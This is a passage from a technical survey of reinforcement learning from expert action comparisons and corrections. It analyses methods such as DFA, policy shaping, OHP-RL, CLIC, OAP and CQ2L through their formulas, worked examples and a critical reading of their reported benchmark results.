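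With a small budget, many actions are never compared with any other. If the expert compares only a and b and prefers a, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A policy that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.01, 0.001 and 0.989, even though the second policy almost always takes c, which the expert has never judged.

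A single answer also has too much influence on the two actions it compares. The loss keeps falling as b's probability approaches zero, so minimizing it pushes the policy toward never taking b, even if b is only slightly worse or the expert made a mistake. In practice, the learner has to stop training early or combine the loss with something that limits how much the policy changes.

In a tabular policy, an answer about one state also has no effect on other states. In a neural network, it can affect similar states, but the theorem does not cover neural networks, so it does not guarantee which states will change.

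### How Khorasani and colleagues tested DFA

No people took part in the experiments. In six control tasks, such as making simulated bodies walk, hop and swim, DFA produced its own preferences. For a stored state, it compared the action the agent had chosen there with the action the agent had chosen in the most similar other stored state, and marked the one with the higher current Q-value estimate as preferred.

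After 10 million steps of interaction per run, DFA had matched or beaten SAC on all six tasks, with smoother progress. On one task, in which a car must climb out of a valley, Khorasani and colleagues found no settings that let SAC learn at all. The DFA agent still learned its Q-values from numerical rewards, although they conclude that such rewards become unnecessary once the preferences agree with the optimal Q-values. It also made 256 comparisons at every training step, so after 391 steps it had passed 100,000, the entire budget of Yang and colleagues.

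These preferences do not fit the theorem well either, because the action with the higher Q-value was always preferred, while the theorem assumes that the worse action is sometimes preferred. The results are good evidence that the loss can replace SAC's usual policy update, but they do not show how well it would work with a few answers from an outside expert.

The other main experiment withheld the rewards from DFA. An agent moved for 20 steps on a five-by-five grid with random rewards in some cells, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. Simulated annotators compared whole trajectories by total reward, following the Bradley–Terry model, and a majority vote decided each comparison. DFA learned faster than methods that first fitted a reward model, and it performed nearly as well as an algorithm given the true rewards. It also beat an earlier method that needs no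 reward model, though Khorasani and colleagues had to rebuild that method because its code was unavailable.

In the main figure, 500 annotators voted on each query, which removes most of the noise. If two trajectories differ by 0.1 in total reward, a single annotator does little better than chance, but a majority of 500 picks the better one about 87 per cent of the time. At the listed settings of 100,000 rounds with one pair each, a full run would need 50 million votes. Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern on larger grids, including one with a single annotator per query. The theorem describes an expert comparing two actions in a single state, but none of the experiments tested this case.

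### Approving or disapproving of single actions

Policy shaping uses a different kind of answer. After the agent acts, a person may call the action right or wrong. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each label as evidence about which action is optimal. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

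P(action is optimal) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

If C is 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 80 per cent and two give 94 per cent. A "right" and a "wrong" cancel out.

If only one action in the state can be optimal, the labels for the other actions count as well. The probability of each action is then proportional to

C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

With one "right" for the drug, one "wrong" for the fluid and no label for waiting, the drug gets 76 per cent, waiting 19 per cent and the fluid 5 per cent. The agent multiplies these figures by the probabilities it has learned from its own experience of rewards, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If those probabilities were 20 per cent for the drug, 30 per cent for waiting and 50 per cent for the fluid, the combined figures would be 65, 24 and 10 per cent. As the agent gains experience, its own probabilities favour one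 action more strongly and can outweigh a few mistaken labels.

A preference for the drug over the fluid is weaker evidence than labelling the drug "right" and the fluid "wrong". To call the drug right, the doctor has to know that no other treatment is better, but to prefer it to the fluid, the doctor needs no opinion about waiting. If the learner treats the preference as those two labels, it gives waiting only a 19 per cent probability of being the best action, even when waiting is in fact best. It might be more suitable to assume that the doctor picks the best action 80 per cent of the time when it is one of the two, and picks at random when it is not. Bayes' rule then gives the drug 53 per cent and the fluid 13 per cent, and waiting stays at one third.

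Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of the video games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, using a program to label the agent's actions. They scored each method by its improvement over an agent without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. When the program labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in *Pac-Man* and 0.45 in *Frogger*, while the best method that converted labels into rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the program labelled half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, policy shaping still scored higher in *Frogger* (0.22 against 0.09) but scored lower in *Pac-Man* (0.13 against 0.25).

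The method needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent learn as if it had received almost no feedback. An estimate of 1.0 improved results in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare, as they are for a learner with a small query budget.

The original method also counts labels separately for each state, so a label in one state has no effect in others. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that estimates from noisy labels whether an action is optimal. In simulations, this version matched or beat the alternatives on average.

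### Reading a takeover as a preference

A person supervising a robot often gives comparisons without being asked. When the person takes the controls, they replace the action the robot just proposed with a different one in the same state. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the person's action as preferred and the robot's as rejected.

Their loss uses distances between actions instead of probabilities:

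loss = g(s) × (distance from the policy's action to the preferred action − distance from the policy's action to the rejected action)

The factor g(s), called a gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the preference counts in each state. A neural network learns it. In states where the person took over, the gate's target is a logistic function of the Q-value of the person's action minus the Q-value of the action the policy would take now. The target is 0.88 if the person's action has a Q-value higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. In states without a takeover, training pushes the gate towards zero. The robot also learns from a reward of 1 for completing the task, and it starts with a few successful demonstrations.

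The distance loss cannot determine the right action by itself. Suppose the robot proposes moving 0 centimetres and the person moves it 1 centimetre to the right. Before the gate is applied, the loss is −1 whether the policy's new action is 1, 2 or 10 centimetres to the right. The preference gives the robot a direction, but the robot has to learn how far to move from the task reward.

Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm on three real tasks with occasional human takeovers and then measured how often it succeeded alone. They compared OHP-RL with five other ways of using takeovers:

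| Method | How it uses a takeover | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | As a preference that changes the policy | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI | As an action to imitate, alongside the task reward | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP, modified | As a preference that changes the Q-values | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | As extra data for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
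| HG-DAgger | As an action to imitate, without a task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | As a guide to the Q-values, without a task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |

OHP-RL clearly outperforms SILRI on the ball task, but the two are almost level on the sandbag task. In a further sandbag test, the operator stopped steering the arm towards the correct path and only moved it away from danger. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while SILRI's fell from 66 to 30 per cent. A move away from danger is better than what the robot was doing but is a poor action to copy, so it makes sense that treating it as a comparison did less harm.

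Without the task-reward objective for the policy, success on the bell task dropped to 34 per cent, as the ambiguity in the loss would suggest. With the gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere, success was 76 per cent. A gate trained towards a constant 0.5 in takeover states and towards zero elsewhere reached 100 per cent, though the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. The method therefore needed to learn where preferences applied, and comparing Q-values mainly made the robot faster.

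In a takeover, unlike a query, the person chooses the state. They step in where the robot is visibly going wrong, which is often where a comparison is most useful, but they have to watch the robot the whole time. Takeovers also produce some false comparisons. A takeover usually lasts several steps, and at each one the algorithm marks the robot's proposed action as rejected, even if the person would no longer have objected to it. The gate can reduce the effect of these false comparisons if the Q-values are accurate.

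### Learning a set of acceptable actions

When actions are continuous, almost every action goes unjudged, like action c in the earlier example. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2026) argues that a pairwise loss orders two actions but leaves the rest of the space largely unconstrained. A policy can satisfy every comparison and still put most of its probability on bad actions.

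How serious this is depends on the kind of policy. A policy whose probabilities form a bell curve of fixed, equal width in every direction can make one action more likely than another only by moving its centre closer to the first, which also changes the probabilities of all other actions. A more flexible policy can add a small peak at the preferred action and leave everything else alone. Li and colleagues trained a flexible policy with a pairwise method on four simulated tasks. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time on one and never on the other three.

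Their remedy, called CLIC, turns each correction into a set of acceptable actions. Suppose the robot's action is the point (0, 0) and the teacher's is (1, 0). The weakest interpretation accepts every action closer to the teacher's than to the robot's, which is half of the space and includes (10, 0). CLIC can narrow this in two ways:

- If the teacher shows only a direction, it accepts a cone of actions that opens in that direction.
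- If the teacher shows the action to take, it accepts a ball around that action. With a radius of half the distance between the two actions, the ball includes (1.4, 0) but not (10, 0).

Training then shifts the policy's probability onto actions in the acceptable set. As in policy shaping, the algorithm multiplies each action's current probability by a measure of how well it fits the feedback. Later corrections in similar states narrow the set further.

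On the same four tasks, the flexible policy succeeded 95 per cent of the time on average with cones and 97 per cent with balls. When the teacher's actions were accurate, exact imitation with a diffusion policy, which is also flexible, did just as well, at 96 per cent. When those actions contained random errors, imitation fell to 34 per cent, while both versions of CLIC stayed above 90 per cent. The shape of the set has to suit the feedback. When the teacher gave only directions, the policy still succeeded 93 per cent of the time with cones but failed completely with balls, because the balls excluded the best action.

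The teacher in these simulations was a program that could correct the robot at every second step for 160 episodes. Li and colleagues also had people correct a real robot arm. In the hardest version of a task where the arm pushed one object into another, CLIC succeeded from 8 of 10 starting positions, while a diffusion policy trained by imitation on the same data succeeded from 3.

In *JevVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in continuous control. A model can correctly rank all the actions it has seen and still give an unreliable direction for improving an action that lies between them. They therefore train their model on directions as well as rankings where the data allow it.

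Sets of acceptable actions are harder to justify when the expert has only chosen between two options. A teacher who corrects a robot suggests an action or a direction that should help, whereas an expert answering a query may be choosing between two bad actions. Even the half-space can then exclude the best action. Suppose the best dose of a drug is 5 milligrams and an overdose is much more dangerous than an underdose. A doctor choosing between 1 and 7 milligrams picks 1. The best dose is closer to 7, so a learner that accepts only doses closer to 1 rules it out.

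## Correcting a policy learned from a fixed dataset

For each state, a fixed dataset records one action that has already been tried. A query can help determine whether the policy should stay near that action or move away from it. Offline-with-Action-Preferences (OAP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first method to use such queries in offline learning. OAP uses the answers to adjust a safeguard in an existing offline algorithm, whereas DFA and the ranking methods learn their policies mainly from the answers.

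### The safeguard in TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and added a penalty for leaving the data. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise the average of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the policy action and a is the dataset action. The first term draws the policy towards actions with high estimated values. The second pulls it back towards the recorded action. ("BC" stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating the data.)

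The number λ sets the balance between imitation and the value estimates. If actions range from −1 to 1, the imitation penalty is at most 4 for each component of the action, while Q-values can be in the hundreds. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. Changing the 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but performance on some tasks dropped at 1, which is closer to imitation, and at 4, which gives the value estimates more influence.

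The penalty depends only on distance, so a policy that has found a better action is penalized as much as one at the same distance that has chosen a worse action because its value was overestimated. The algorithm often can't determine from the dataset alone which has happened, so OAP uses queries to get the missing information.

### Moving the target

OAP works as follows:

1. Train the policy with the TD3+BC objective, using the dataset action as the target in every state.
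2. Every 100,000 training steps, rank the states in the dataset by the squared distance between the policy action and the dataset action.
3. Query the expert about the 10,000 most distant pairs, giving priority to states without an answer.
4. Make the preferred action the new target in each of those states. A ranker trained on the answers chooses the targets for the remaining states.
5. Continue training with the new targets.

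Ten rounds use up the budget of 100,000 queries. If ã is the preferred action, the objective becomes

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − ã)²

Suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1. In some state, the dataset action is 0.2 and the policy action is 0.8, so the TD3+BC penalty is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. If the expert prefers the policy action, the target moves from 0.2 to 0.8 and the penalty falls to 0. If the expert prefers the dataset action, both stay the same.

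An answer in favour of the dataset action normally changes nothing in that state, because 0.2 was already the target. It does not lower the value estimate that drew the policy to 0.8. It helps only by training the ranker or by undoing the ranker's earlier wrong guess about that state.

If the expert prefers the policy action, however, the policy can move further than the expert approved. Suppose λQ increases linearly with a slope of 1.2. Under the original penalty, the policy settles at 0.8, where the penalty also has a slope of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Once the answer changes the penalty's target to 0.8, the two slopes balance at 1.4, which is out of range, so the policy moves to 1, an action the expert has never compared with anything. On a large dataset, OAP is also unlikely to ask about this state again, since it gives priority to states without an answer.

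### What the two propositions guarantee

Yang and colleagues support OAP with two propositions about the behaviour policy, which is the policy that produced the data. They compare it with a revised behaviour policy, which takes the preferred action wherever the original took the dataset action. Write J for a policy's expected total reward. The first proposition assumes that the expert's Q-values, Q*, are accurate:

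J(revised) − J(original) ≈ average of [Q*(s, preferred action) − Q*(s, dataset action)] ≥ 0

The average runs over the states in the dataset. It cannot be negative, because the expert always picks the action with the higher value.

The second proposition allows for an expert with faulty values, Q̂:

J(revised) − J(original) ≳ average of [Q̂(s, preferred action) − Q̂(s, dataset action)] − 2(ε₁ + ε₂)ρ

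Here ε₁ is the largest error in the value of a preferred action and ε₂ is the largest error in the value of a dataset action. The factor ρ is the behaviour policy's discounted number of visits to its most visited state. It lies between 1/[N(1 − γ)] and 1/(1 − γ), where N is the number of different states in the dataset. Yang and colleagues expect ρ to be near the lower end for a large and varied dataset, and conclude that OAP tolerates wrong answers.

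That conclusion holds only if the behaviour policy visits all states almost equally often. With γ = 0.99 and a million states, ρ ranges from 0.0001 to 100, so if both errors equal 1, the amount to subtract ranges from 0.0004 to 400. The lowest amount requires the policy to visit all million states equally often. If every episode begins in the same state, ρ is at least 1 and the amount is at least 4, ten thousand times the lowest.

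Spreading the visits evenly would still not be enough, because the proof contains a faulty step. It replaces the sum of the errors over all states with twice the largest error in any one state, citing a lemma about the difference between two probability distributions. The lemma does not apply to value errors, which are not probabilities. If a million states each have an error of 1, the sum is a million, not 2. Without the lemma, the amount to subtract is (ε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − γ), or 200 in this example, however evenly the visits are spread. The discounted visits also multiply the expert's apparent gains by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. The revised policy is therefore sure to be better only if the average apparent gain per visit exceeds ε₁ + ε₂, and errors matter little only when they are small compared with the gains.

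Both propositions also assume that the two policies visit the same states about equally often. Yang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the queries cover a small part of the data, but the ranker can change the targets in all the rest. Even a single change can break the assumption. In the earlier example of the difficult manoeuvre, if the behaviour policy goes left and the expert prefers right, the first proposition predicts a gain of 7, but a revised policy that succeeds only half the time loses 2. The approximation gives no weight to what happens in the manoeuvre because the original policy never reached it.

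Finally, neither proposition covers the policy that OAP trains. OAP trains it to achieve high estimated value as well as to stay near its targets, and it can end up beyond both actions the expert compared, as it did when it moved to 1. The case for OAP therefore depends on experiments, including one in which even poor simulated experts improved the result.

### How OAP performed

Yang and colleagues tested OAP on 20 D4RL datasets with TD3+BC as the base algorithm. They compared it with offline training alone and with online fine-tuning, in which the agent trains offline and then takes 100,000 steps in the simulator with the true rewards. OAP instead queried a simulated expert that had itself trained on millions of steps. These are the average normalised scores:

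| Tasks | Offline training | Online fine-tuning | OAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (12 datasets) | 56.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 24.6 | 22.6 | 48.6 |
| Adroit (2 datasets) | 70.5 | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| All 20 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 62.2 |

The gains given in the abstract, 29 per cent on average and 98 per cent on AntMaze, are over offline training. OAP scored about 20 per cent higher than fine-tuning overall.

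On the Gym tasks, the 1.7-point difference from fine-tuning is too small to mean much, because each average has a typical uncertainty of about 3 points and OAP scored higher on only seven of the twelve datasets. The gain on AntMaze is much larger, and most of it comes from the two medium-sized mazes, where OAP raised the score from 1.4 to 62.0 and from 1.0 to 54.5. In the two large mazes, it still scored 0 and 9.4.

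The Adroit result is weaker evidence about learning from few answers than it seems, because one of the two datasets, pen-human, holds only about 5,000 steps, and a single round of 10,000 queries was more than enough to cover it. On the larger pen-cloned dataset, OAP scored 73.5, compared with 66.8 for fine-tuning and 56.2 for offline training.

OAP lost to at least one of the alternatives on six datasets:

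| Dataset | Offline training | Online fine-tuning | OAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.1 | 32.3 | 24.0 |
| Walker2d, random | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 81.1 | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 85.4 | 94.5 | 83.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.7 | 102.5 | 85.9 |
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 94.4 | 72.8 | 90.4 |

Some of these losses have likely explanations. With medium-expert data, staying close to the recorded actions already works well, and loosening this constraint brings little benefit. In random data, the agent seldom gets into a position from which it could run well, and queries only compare actions in states the dataset already contains, whereas fine-tuning adds new ones. In the smallest maze, the offline policy was already better than the simulated expert, which scored 91.

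Yang and colleagues also tested whether OAP departed from the recorded actions where doing so gained value. On a hopping dataset and a maze dataset, they measured how far each trained policy's actions were from the recorded ones and how much value the change gained. OAP's policy differed most from the data, and its largest departures usually gained value. The fine-tuned policy also differed from the data more than the offline policy did, but more of its departures lost value. Because they measured these gains with Q*, the same function they used to answer the queries, the test shows that OAP followed the expert's judgement but is not independent evidence that the judgement was right.

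### When to ask

A learner with a fixed budget can spread its queries over training or save them until the end. Yang and colleagues compared ten rounds of 10,000 queries with a version that finished offline training before using any of its 100,000 queries. Both schedules did about equally well on the Gym tasks, but spreading out the queries worked much better on AntMaze and Adroit. For fine-tuning, spreading out the 100,000 online steps in the same way made little difference.

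Yang and colleagues had expected this because they thought it better to correct a policy early than to change one that has already converged. Early correction may help because each round of queries covers actions that the policy has recently adopted, partly because of earlier answers, so later queries can catch new mistakes. If all the queries come at the end, the policy's errors have already spread through its value estimates, and the answers change the targets without correcting those estimates.

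### How a correct answer can corrupt the value estimates

TD3+BC restrains the policy. Many other offline algorithms restrain the value estimates instead, and moving the targets works badly for them. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, is the best-known example. It lowers the estimated values of policy actions and raises those of dataset actions, so that the policy has less reason to leave the data. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted action queries to this algorithm and called the result Conservative Query Q-Learning, or CQ2L. It trains the value function to minimise the average of

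w × [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, ã)] + ½ × [Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))]²

The first part is the CQL safeguard, weighted by w, with the preferred action ã in place of the dataset action. The second part is the usual update for the value of the dataset action.

When the preferred action is the dataset action, the first part raises its estimated value, and the second keeps that value near what the recorded reward and next state support. The second part doesn't limit the estimate in this way for a preferred action far from the data. Suppose the dataset action 0.2 is worth 5, the policy action 0.8 is worth 6, and the expert correctly prefers 0.8. At first the policy action and the preferred action are the same, so the two values in the first part cancel. If the policy then moves to 0.9, training lowers the estimated value of 0.9 and raises that of 0.8. The dataset contains no record of what happens after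 0.8, so the estimate for 0.8 can pass 6 and keep rising.

The expert said only that action 0.8 is better than action 0.2, not by how much. If the estimated value of 0.8 reaches 20, the policy chooses that action again, and the updates carry the error back to earlier states. A neural network may also raise its estimates for other unfamiliar actions near 0.8, including bad ones.

Zhou and colleagues call this problem query shift, meaning that the queried actions lie far outside the dataset's distribution. OAP is prone to query shift because it selects the most distant pairs. When Zhou and colleagues applied OAP to CQL, performance fell substantially.

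### Asking only about familiar actions

CQ2L needs some way to tell whether an action is familiar before it asks about it. It uses a Morse neural network, a type of model that Dherin, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Morse Neural Networks for Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed for, among other things, detecting inputs unlike the training data. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, had already adapted it to offline reinforcement learning, and CQ2L uses it in much the same way. The network receives a state and an action and tries to reproduce the action. The score is

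M(s, a) = e^(−k²d²/2)

where d is the distance between the action and the network's output, and k is a scale that the designer chooses. With k = 2, a distance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.98 and a distance of 1 gives 0.14. Training pushes the score towards 1 for recorded actions and towards 0 for random actions in the same states. A good action that appears only rarely in the data can therefore score as high as a common one.

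The scores varied so much from one dataset to another that no single cut-off suited them all. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores over the whole dataset and set

threshold = μ − nσ

If the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, then n = 2 gives a threshold of 0.7. A larger n allows less familiar actions, which may bring larger improvements but also more risk to the value estimates. In each round, CQ2L ranks the pairs by distance, as OAP does, drops those whose policy action scores below the threshold, and queries the most distant pairs that remain.

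A dataset can contain good evidence about an action even when that action is far from the one recorded in a given state. For example, it may record 0.2 in one state and 0.8 in a very similar one. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt criticise TD3+BC for penalising a policy that chooses 0.8 in the first state despite this evidence. Such pairs of actions are suitable for a human to compare because they differ clearly and the learner can estimate the value of both.

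### Varying the strength of the constraint

OAP keeps applying its penalty at full strength after the policy has improved. An answer from the first round can still hold the policy near 0.8 at the end of training, when it may have found something better. CQ2L therefore makes the strength w depend on how familiar the policy's current action is. The simplest version is

w = w₀ × (1 − M)

where w₀ is the maximum strength. An action with a score of 1 is then free of the constraint, and an action with a score of 0 meets its full force. In practice, most scores were high, so this version left the constraint too weak nearly everywhere. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a curve that also uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A form that behaves as they describe is

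w = w₀ × (1 − M)^σ × e^(−M/(βμ))

where β controls the slope. Take μ = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and β = 1. An action with a score of 0.95 now meets 26 per cent of the maximum strength instead of 5 per cent, while one with a score of 0.5 meets 54 per cent instead of 50. The strength still falls to zero as the score reaches 1.

The filter and the constraint's varying strength are meant to work together. When the policy action is familiar, the constraint is weak and the policy mostly follows its value estimates. When the action is near the edge of the data, a query can show whether it is worth taking. When the action is far outside the data, CQ2L makes no query, and the constraint pulls the policy strongly towards the dataset action or a preferred action from an earlier round. CQ2L has no ranker because Zhou and colleagues doubt that one can produce reliable pseudo-labels for continuous actions.

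### How CQ2L performed

With 90,000 queries to a simulated expert, CQ2L averaged 91.4 on nine MuJoCo datasets and 75.8 on six AntMaze datasets. Zhou and colleagues compared it with algorithms that took 250,000 online steps after offline training. One was SPOT (*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), which keeps the policy within the range of the recorded actions and is easy to fine-tune after offline training.

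| Method | Extra information | MuJoCo | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | None | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| CQL, fine-tuned | 250,000 online steps | 82.39 | 67.56 |
| SPOT, fine-tuned | 250,000 online steps | 88.1 | 76.35 |
| OAP | 100,000 queries | 82.3 | 48.6 |
| CQ2L | 90,000 queries | 91.4 | 75.8 |

CQ2L clearly improved on CQL, especially in the two large mazes, where the scores rose from 23.5 and 22.5 to 65.4 and 73.2. Fine-tuned SPOT scored half a point higher than CQ2L on AntMaze as a whole, a negligible difference given that scores on single mazes vary by as much as 19 points between runs. SPOT was better in the medium mazes and CQ2L in the large ones.

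With more interaction, SPOT would have been well ahead. In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it averages about 95 on the same version of AntMaze after a million steps of fine-tuning. On these tasks, 90,000 answers therefore helped about as much as 250,000 steps of interaction with SPOT, but left the policy far below the level that longer fine-tuning can reach.

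Zhou and colleagues tested the filter and the varying strength separately on four tasks. On the two MuJoCo tasks, most of the improvement came from the varying strength, and the filter mattered little. They attribute this to frequent rewards, which make the value updates reliable, and to data that cover the possible situations well. On the two AntMaze tasks, the filter was important. Rewards are rare there and the data have gaps, so an unfamiliar action is more likely to receive a badly inflated value. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that a preferred action near the data can link two recorded journeys that did not previously meet, which is the stitching that AntMaze requires.

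The comparison with OAP is much less secure. OAP's code is not public, so Zhou and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper. OAP was built on TD3+BC and tested on version 0 of the AntMaze datasets, while CQ2L was built on CQL and tested on version 2. Comparing each method with its own base algorithm is fairer. On the nine MuJoCo datasets that both papers used, OAP gained 9.5 points over TD3+BC and CQ2L gained 12.3 over CQL. On AntMaze, the gains were 24.0 and 26.8. Measured this way, CQ2L's lead shrinks from 9.1 points to 2.8 on MuJoCo and from 27.2 to 2.8 on AntMaze. CQ2L may still have the better design, since CQL's higher starting scores are harder to improve, but these results do not establish that.

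### How much of the gain came from the answers

CQ2L uses an expert's answers and also varies the constraint with a score that needs no expert. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt tried varying the constraint alone. Their algorithm, TD3-BST, is TD3+BC with a penalty that is zero when the Morse score of the policy action is 1 and grows as the score falls. It averaged 91.2 on the same nine MuJoCo tasks and 87.9 on the six AntMaze tasks without querying an expert.

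That matches CQ2L on MuJoCo and beats it by 12 points on AntMaze. The comparison does not show that the expert's answers were useless, because the two methods build on different algorithms and the papers may not have trained on identical data. But Srinivasan and Knottenbelt also ran a more controlled test, in which they replaced only the policy update rule of another offline algorithm, IQL, with their own. The AntMaze average rose from 62 to 71. Since the varying constraint strength also accounted for most of the improvement on MuJoCo, a good part of CQ2L's improvement probably did not depend on the expert. A clear test would give two copies of CQ2L the same varying constraint and let only one query the expert.

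The choice of base algorithm raises a similar doubt about OAP. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov et al., 2023) improved TD3+BC with known techniques, such as deeper networks and a separate penalty in the value updates. The resulting algorithm, ReBRAC, used no expert answers. It scored 76.8 on AntMaze, versus 28.7 for a carefully tuned TD3+BC, and it scored 103.5 and 91.8 on the two Adroit datasets where OAP scored 101.2 and 73.5.

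One of the changes, which Tarasov and colleagues found vital, was to raise the discount factor on AntMaze from 0.99 to 0.999. A reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent of its value with a factor of 0.99, compared with about 61 per cent with 0.999. OAP used 0.99, so some of the answers it collected may have been compensating for a reward that was too heavily discounted at the start of the maze.

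By August 2026 the gap had widened. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) reports 90.2 on AntMaze and 114.9 and 110.7 on the two Adroit datasets, again without an expert. OAP and CQ2L show that an expert's answers can improve the algorithms these methods build on, but neither shows that answers would still help the best current algorithms.

These competing methods had outside help in choosing their settings. Tarasov and Katzschmann chose among 16 settings for each D4RL dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator, and the original ReBRAC was also tuned on the benchmark. The SPOT paper lists this practice among its own limitations because extensive trials are impractical in real applications. For example, a hospital that cannot let a program experiment on patients could not test 16 candidate policies on them. It could ask a doctor to compare treatments, but neither the OAP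 paper nor the CQ2L paper shows how to choose the method's settings, such as the number n in the threshold, from the answers alone.

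## Choosing which pairs to ask about

OAP queries the pairs whose two actions are furthest apart, and CQ2L first drops pairs with an unfamiliar action. Neither rule estimates how many answers a pair needs or how much the policy would gain from knowing which action is better.

### The cost of close calls

Suppose the drug is slightly better than the fluid for some patient, so the doctor prefers it 55 per cent of the time. The learner asks about this pair n times and follows the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that the majority is wrong:

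P(wrong) ≤ e^(−2n × 0.05²)

The 0.05 is the difference between 55 per cent and an even chance. The learner needs about 600 independent answers to bring the bound below 5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed, and a closer calculation gives about 270, which is still a lot for one pair. If the doctor prefers the drug 73 per cent of the time, the same inequality gives only 29.

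Under the Bradley–Terry model, 55 per cent corresponds to a difference in Q-value of 0.2, and 73 per cent to a difference of 1. A learner that would otherwise guess gains at least 0.09 on average from the 600 answers about the first pair, and at least 0.45 from the 29 answers about the second. The gain per answer is about a hundred times larger for the second, clearer pair.

A learner can't skip pairs of nearly equal actions because it can't identify them in advance. It may be unable to predict an answer because its estimates of the two actions are poor, or because the estimates are good and the actions are nearly equal. More queries help mainly in the first case, but choosing the pairs with predictions nearest to 50 per cent doesn't distinguish between the two.

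Some methods ask more often about pairs that are closely matched. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) tries to find the best language model for each prompt by comparing two models' answers to it. If p is the probability that the first model's answer is preferred, the method chooses each pair with a probability proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of the comparison's result. A pair at 55 per cent therefore gets 2.75 times as many queries as a pair at 90 per cent. This suits the method because it scores every model from its comparisons with all the others. In simulations with 1,000 queries, it often did much better than choosing pairs uniformly. But two evenly matched bad models get as many queries as two evenly matched good ones, even though the learner should never choose either bad model.

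The number of queries a learner needs also depends on how small a difference in reward it has to detect. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulates a robot adapting to its user. In that simulation, about 50 queries were enough to reach a target accuracy when the options in every test pair differed in reward by at least 0.08. Choosing queries carefully helped most, in relative terms, when the options were closer in reward.

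### Asking only when the choice of action is in doubt

Sekhari and colleagues call their algorithm AURORA. Its basic version handles separate decisions, none of which affects the next state. In each state, it works as follows:

1. A regression routine uses the answers so far to predict the difference in value between any two actions.
2. AURORA keeps every preference function that has stayed close to the routine's predictions. A preference function assigns a difference in value to each pair of actions in each state. "Close" means that the squared differences from the predictions, added up over all past queries, come to at most β. The threshold β is large enough that the true function very probably survives.
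3. AURORA lists the action that each surviving function ranks first.
4. If the list contains only one action, AURORA takes it without a query.
5. Otherwise, it draws two actions from the list, asks the expert to compare them and passes the answer to the routine.

Suppose three functions remain. For one patient, all three rank the drug first but disagree about whether waiting is better than the fluid. AURORA gives the drug without making a query. For another patient, two functions rank the drug first and the third ranks the fluid first, so AURORA makes a query.

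The method draws the two actions independently, so it can draw the same one twice. With two actions on the list and equal probabilities, half the queries compare an action with itself and give the learner no information. A practical version could easily skip these queries.

AURORA does not consider how much is at stake. A disagreement about a difference of 0.01 triggers a query just as a disagreement about 0.9 does, so its guarantees depend on the gap. Without constants and logarithmic factors, they are

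regret ≤ min{√(ATβ), A²β²d/Δ}

queries ≤ min{T, A³β³d²/Δ²}

Here A is the number of actions, T is the number of decisions, and Δ is the smallest gap in any state. The eluder dimension d is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer can't be predicted from the earlier ones.

If the list has two or more actions, at least one is worse than the best action, but some surviving function ranks it first. Under the true function, which also survives, that action loses to the best one by at least the gap Δ. The two functions therefore differ by at least Δ on this pair of listed actions, and the eluder dimension limits how often a disagreement that large can recur.

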